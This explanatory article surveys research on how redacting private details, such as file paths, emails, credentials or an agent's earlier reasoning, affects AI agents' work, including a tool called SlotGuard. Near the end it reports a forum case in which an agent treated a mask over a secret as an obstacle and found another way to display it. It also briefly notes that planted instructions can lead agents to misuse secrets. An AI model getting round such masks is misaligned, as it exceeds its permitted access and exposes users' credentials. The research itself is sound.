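With the constant mask, the agent can't tell the two addresses apart, so it can't confirm the fault or check its repair. A careful agent could still run a command that copies the value from the first line to the third without displaying it, but a less careful one might rewrite the file from what it has read and overwrite all three addresses with the mask. No program could restore them from the mask alone, because it stands for two different values.

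With numbered tags, the fault is obvious, and the agent writes `invoices = [EMAIL_1]`. This repair is correct if a local program turns the tag back into Ruth's address before saving the file. Otherwise the file contains the tag, which the invoicing software rejects because it has no @ sign. If the agent checks the format of the addresses it has read before making the repair, all three fail, and it may try to repair addresses that were never broken.

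The surrogates pass every format check, and the agent makes the right change. But they make contacts from the same company appear to work for two different companies, so the agent might warn that invoices are about to go to an outside firm. If the local program fails to restore the real address, the invoices go to joan@hartwell.example, and nothing in the file looks wrong.

### A placeholder in real code

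Developers have run into at least one of these failures. In *Cursor Cloud is redacting environment variable values found in code*, an undated thread on the support forum of the programming tool Cursor, a user reported that agents had begun changing lines unrelated to their task. The agents replaced any value in the code that matched one of the user's stored settings with [REDACTED].

A staff member said the likely cause was that Cursor replaced the values of settings marked as redacted with [REDACTED] in everything the model could read, including files. The model could then write [REDACTED] over the real value when it saved a file. The user confirmed that the setting was not really a secret and that marking it as an ordinary one should solve the problem. Staff later said they had fixed the fault.

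The thread is good evidence that this can happen in a commercial product, but not of how often it happens. The explanation is the staff member's diagnosis rather than the result of a test.

### How SlotGuard keeps text usable

SlotGuard, the tool that hides private details in an agent's transcript before the model's provider receives it, is meant to prevent such failures. Xia and Park argue that simple placeholders break agents' work because they remove clues the model needs. A model can tell from a file's path what kind of file it is, which folder it belongs to and how to refer to it in a command. Replacing the path with the label PATH removes all of this information along with the private part.

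SlotGuard therefore replaces only part of a file path. For example, it changes `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` to `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`. This hides the user, the company and the document's subject, but the model can still work with a PDF in a legal folder. SlotGuard replaces passwords and keys with false values in the same format.

The tool runs on the user's side, between the agent's tools and the provider:

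1. It searches each tool result for file locations, email addresses, computer names, credentials and similar details. Most of this relies on fixed rules. A small local model can suggest further items, such as a revealing file name, but SlotGuard accepts a suggestion only if those exact words are in the text and the type is one it allows.
2. It gives each private value a replacement and records the pair in a table that lasts for the session. For values other than credentials, the identifier is a keyed hash of the type and the value.
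3. The provider's model receives the rewritten text and replies with an action that uses the replacements.
4. Before the action runs, SlotGuard checks that the replacement is in its table, has the expected type and refers to something within the permitted folders. It then puts the real value back for that action only.
5. The result of the action goes through the first step again.

A plain search-and-replace misses secrets that a transcript splits into pieces. SlotGuard also records links between each protected value and the fragments or altered forms that appear later. With these links, none of the planted credentials could be recovered. In a separate test on 30 simulated sessions, SlotGuard removed all 20,814 characters that the researchers had marked as sensitive in file locations and similar text, while 93.6% of the 9,229 locations kept their file extension.

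Every rewritten location also converted back correctly when the values were restored, and SlotGuard rejected all 64 invalid replacements that the researchers wrote to trick it. It mishandled one input in a harder set of 24.

### What SlotGuard's task results measure

Xia and Park gave four models the same 200 tasks under four conditions. The third column covers placeholders modelled on those of VibeGuard, an existing redaction tool. Each placeholder contains a type and a code, and a local program can replace it with the original text.

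| Model | Original text | Generic labels | Typed placeholders | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

A second test used file locations from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work. The model had to pick out the right file. It scored zero with generic labels, 27% to 37% with typed placeholders, and 88% to 95% with SlotGuard, close to the scores on unredacted text.

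The near-zero scores for generic labels are weak evidence about the models' reasoning, because when every file location becomes the same label, no program can turn the model's answer back into a particular file. Typed placeholders are a fairer comparison because a program can restore them, but they also scored poorly. They hide the whole location, which probably left the model too little information to tell which file a task needed. SlotGuard does better partly because it reveals more information.

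The tests are also narrow. The researchers generated the 200 tasks, and the 160 items in the second test come from only 40 file locations, each placed in four different folders. In the second test, the model had to choose the right file but not finish the job. Xia and Park say the tool still needs testing on real agents' transcripts.

### When the task doesn't need the hidden words

Redaction hurts performance much less when the hidden details have little to do with the question. Saha and colleagues trained three small language models to sort unredacted text into categories, then tested them on redacted text. In one task, the models had to choose which of 20 purposes a doctor had in each turn of a conversation with a patient. In the other, they had to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation.

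On the court cases, replacing private items with type tags or XXXX lowered the scores by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and replacing them with random strings lowered the scores by at most 0.03. The court documents contained 86 private items on average, yet the loss was no larger in the documents with the most items. Saha and colleagues also found limited effects on the medical task. Neither task depends much on people's names or requires the model to act.

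In a test of agent teams reported in *Facts Without Rules* (2026), a program deleted forbidden phrases from the notes that one agent passed to another. No exact copies of the phrases remained in the notes from the two main models, and the agents still succeeded at 99.8% and 99.7% of their tasks. A manual check of the riskiest notes found that some of the forbidden information survived in other words.

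A redaction tool can also hide information the task needs. When Yashwant and colleagues built their résumé redactor, the name recogniser tagged "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person. Without a list of exceptions, the tool would have hidden a warehouse skill from the model listing the applicant's skills.

### Training on redacted text

Training a model on redacted text can also greatly reduce its score. In *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, Sadani and Kumar (2026) trained a small program on 400 synthetic forms to find personal details, then tested it on 100 unredacted ones.

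| Training text | Share of details found | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 0.960 |
| Surrogates | 49.3% | 0.656 |
| Type tags | 0% | 0.000 |

The zero is expected, because a program that has seen only [PERSON] where names should be can't have learned what names look like. The result is a good reason not to train a name finder on tagged text, but it doesn't predict how well an existing model reasons about a tagged document.

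The surrogates came from Faker. In a smaller comparison, Faker's surrogates gave an F1 of 0.506, while surrogates chosen mostly by a small language model gave 0.346. The model's choices read more naturally, but Sadani and Kumar attribute the lower score to a lack of variety.

In an early version, the model copied "Alice Johnson" from its instructions and used it to replace a Chinese, a Japanese and a German name. An agent reading the redacted documents together could have mistaken the three people for one. Using different examples in the instructions for each name stopped this particular failure.

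Hiding names might also improve some judgements. A model that sees names could treat people differently based on the sex or ethnicity those names suggest, or it could recall a famous case instead of weighing the evidence in the file. The court experiment can't detect either effect, because it measured overall accuracy and didn't compare people with different kinds of names. The evidence that hiding text can help is more direct when the text is the model's own earlier reasoning.

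### Hiding a model's earlier reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before each action. On the next turn, the surrounding program can keep that reasoning in the context window or drop it. If the program drops it, the model still has its earlier actions and their results but not the reasoning behind them.

Providers differ on whether to keep a model's reasoning from earlier turns. According to Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, OpenAI recommends carrying it forward and Google warns that results may suffer without it, while Anthropic removes it from older turns and DeepSeek advises discarding it. When a service moves a conversation from one provider's model to another's, the earlier reasoning commonly disappears altogether.

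Li and colleagues measured the effect on eight open models, using tasks that required several turns of tool use. An automatic checker decided whether each session ended correctly. The second column gives the results with the reasoning deleted from all earlier turns.

| Model | Success with earlier reasoning | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% |
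| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 37.4% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% |

Size doesn't explain the differences, since the three models with 32 billion parameters include both the worst affected and one that was hardly affected. R1-Distill-14B did improve, but from a baseline near zero. The experiment also can't show whether models fail because they need the missing information or because they are confused by a kind of gap that never occurred in their training.

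The success rates don't capture some odd behaviour. On one task, Qwen3-8B finished in 6 tool calls with its earlier reasoning and needed 410 without it. Baichuan-M2-32B often failed quietly, as in one session where it changed folder once and then stopped. R1-Distill-14B tended to repeat itself, especially when the researchers deleted only the first 40% of turns. The share of its sessions with a repeated call rose from 17% to 66%, and in one session it issued the same command 418 times.

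Other studies disagree about whether earlier reasoning helps:

- *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that keeping it improved Qwen3-8B by roughly 3% to 5% on multi-turn tasks from the same benchmark family, where Li and colleagues found no clear effect.
- *DeepTool* (2026) reports an improvement on all seven of its benchmarks for a model trained to alternate between thinking and using tools.
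- MiniMax (2025), the developer of the M2 model, published scores of 87 with earlier reasoning and 64 without it on one benchmark, but only 69.4 and 67.2 on a programming benchmark. The company was making the case for keeping the reasoning.
- In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), keeping it lowered a Qwen model's average scores on three of four conversational tasks and raised them on the fourth.

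Some of the disagreement probably comes from the tasks and from how each developer trained its model. Small tests also add to it. In an earlier run with 40 tasks, GLM-Z1-32B seemed to lose 10 percentage points without its reasoning, but with 794 tasks the loss was 1.3 points, which could be chance.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) suggests another reason why results vary. Agents that could reason afresh on each turn made few violations, whether or not they still had their earlier reasoning. Keeping the earlier reasoning helped more when the model had to answer immediately. Fresh reasoning can apparently make up for much of the missing reasoning, though the agent has to repeat some of the work.

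### Information that exists nowhere else

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, studied when an agent no longer needs its earlier reasoning. Their agent used DeepSeek V4 Flash on 260 tasks. After each step, a second model scored how predictable each block of reasoning was, and a program replaced the most predictable 80% with [SKIP].

The average score rose slightly, from 69.9 to 71.8 out of 100. Security tasks improved by 22.9 points, but programming, office and web tasks all got worse, by 2.2 to 6.4 points.

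A few controlled trials help explain when deleting an agent's reasoning does harm. In one, removing only the latest reasoning cut the agent's score from 0.872 to 0.760, and removing all reasoning cut it to 0.675. Keeping only the latest reasoning did no harm. In another, the agent had already saved the relevant code to a file, and clearing its later reasoning made no difference. The researchers conclude that reasoning matters most while it is the only record of a plan or conclusion.

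The same explanation fits the experiments on other hidden text. A court's decision can be predicted from the facts without the applicant's name, so hiding the name has little effect on the prediction. A file's location may be the only clue to which file a task needs, and hiding all of it makes the task nearly impossible.

### Whether agents react to the mask itself

These experiments remove information, but most don't isolate the effect of the agent seeing that something was removed. An agent might guess the hidden value, draw conclusions from the fact that someone hid it, or try to get around the mask. Evidence for these reactions is limited and comes mainly from single cases.

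When Wang and colleagues hid an error message that the agent had already received, the agent ran another command and got the same error. That looks like a sensible response to missing information, but it also means a hidden tool result doesn't stay hidden if the agent can repeat the action.

In *Agent was able to print Runtime secret*, another report on Cursor's forum, a user described an agent that treated the mask over a secret as an obstacle and found another way to display the secret. The only account of why it did this is the explanation the model gave afterwards, which may not be accurate.

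Xia and Park suggest that a label such as API_KEY can lead a model to conclude that a credential is missing. In a trial with a small model, success fell from 10 of 12 tasks to 6 when they turned off SlotGuard's realistic false credentials. This is consistent with their suggestion, but the difference is only four tasks.

Joshi argues that a refusal message should name who or what refused the action and make clear that the action did not happen, because a bare "denied" may lead an agent to retry or look for a workaround. A mask could likewise indicate that the value exists, that a privacy rule hides it, and that the agent can use it by name. Joshi leaves open whether models still retry a refused action in another form.

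A direct test would give agents the same task with the full text, with the sensitive line masked, and with that line removed. Any difference between the last two versions would come from the visible mask. Researchers could also record how often the agents invented a value, asked the user for it, or tried to recover the original.

### Links that help the agent and the observer

Details that make redacted text easier to work with often make it easier to interpret too. *CAPED* (2026) describes a tool that masks phone screens before a remote agent receives them. The tool uses tags such as [PERSON_1] in both the user's request and the screen so that the agent can tell which entry the request refers to. Anyone else who obtains the request and the screens can use the same tags to follow a person through them.

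SlotGuard involves a similar choice about file locations, because it leaves the end of each one visible. In the 12-task trial, removing that visible end reduced success from 10 tasks to 6, and none of the answers could run as written. Measured privacy stayed the same, but the measure counts only the characters that the researchers had marked as sensitive, so it doesn't count the word "legal" in a folder name. That word might be informative to a provider that also knows which company the user works for. Xia and Park have not tested SlotGuard against an attacker who tries to work out the hidden values from what remains.

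An agent that only needs to use a value, such as a password that a vault or broker holds for it, can work without most of these clues. Docker's *Managing Secrets* describes a similar arrangement, in which the agent's isolated workspace contains only a placeholder for an access token.

Other tasks need the real value for a moment. If CAPED's agent tries to act on a masked part of the screen, the tool can ask the user to uncover it for that action and then mask it again. If the user refuses, the agent has to find another way to do the task. The published results mostly cover the automatic masking, so they don't establish how often users would be asked or whether they would start approving requests without reading them.

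Joshi describes the same difficulty with a programming project's settings files, which often contain secrets. If the agent can read them, someone who plants instructions in a web page or document may be able to make it misuse what it finds. If it can't, it can't do some ordinary work. What an agent should be allowed to see depends on its job. It has to know which records belong to the same person to merge two customers' accounts, but it can upload a finished report without knowing who is in it.
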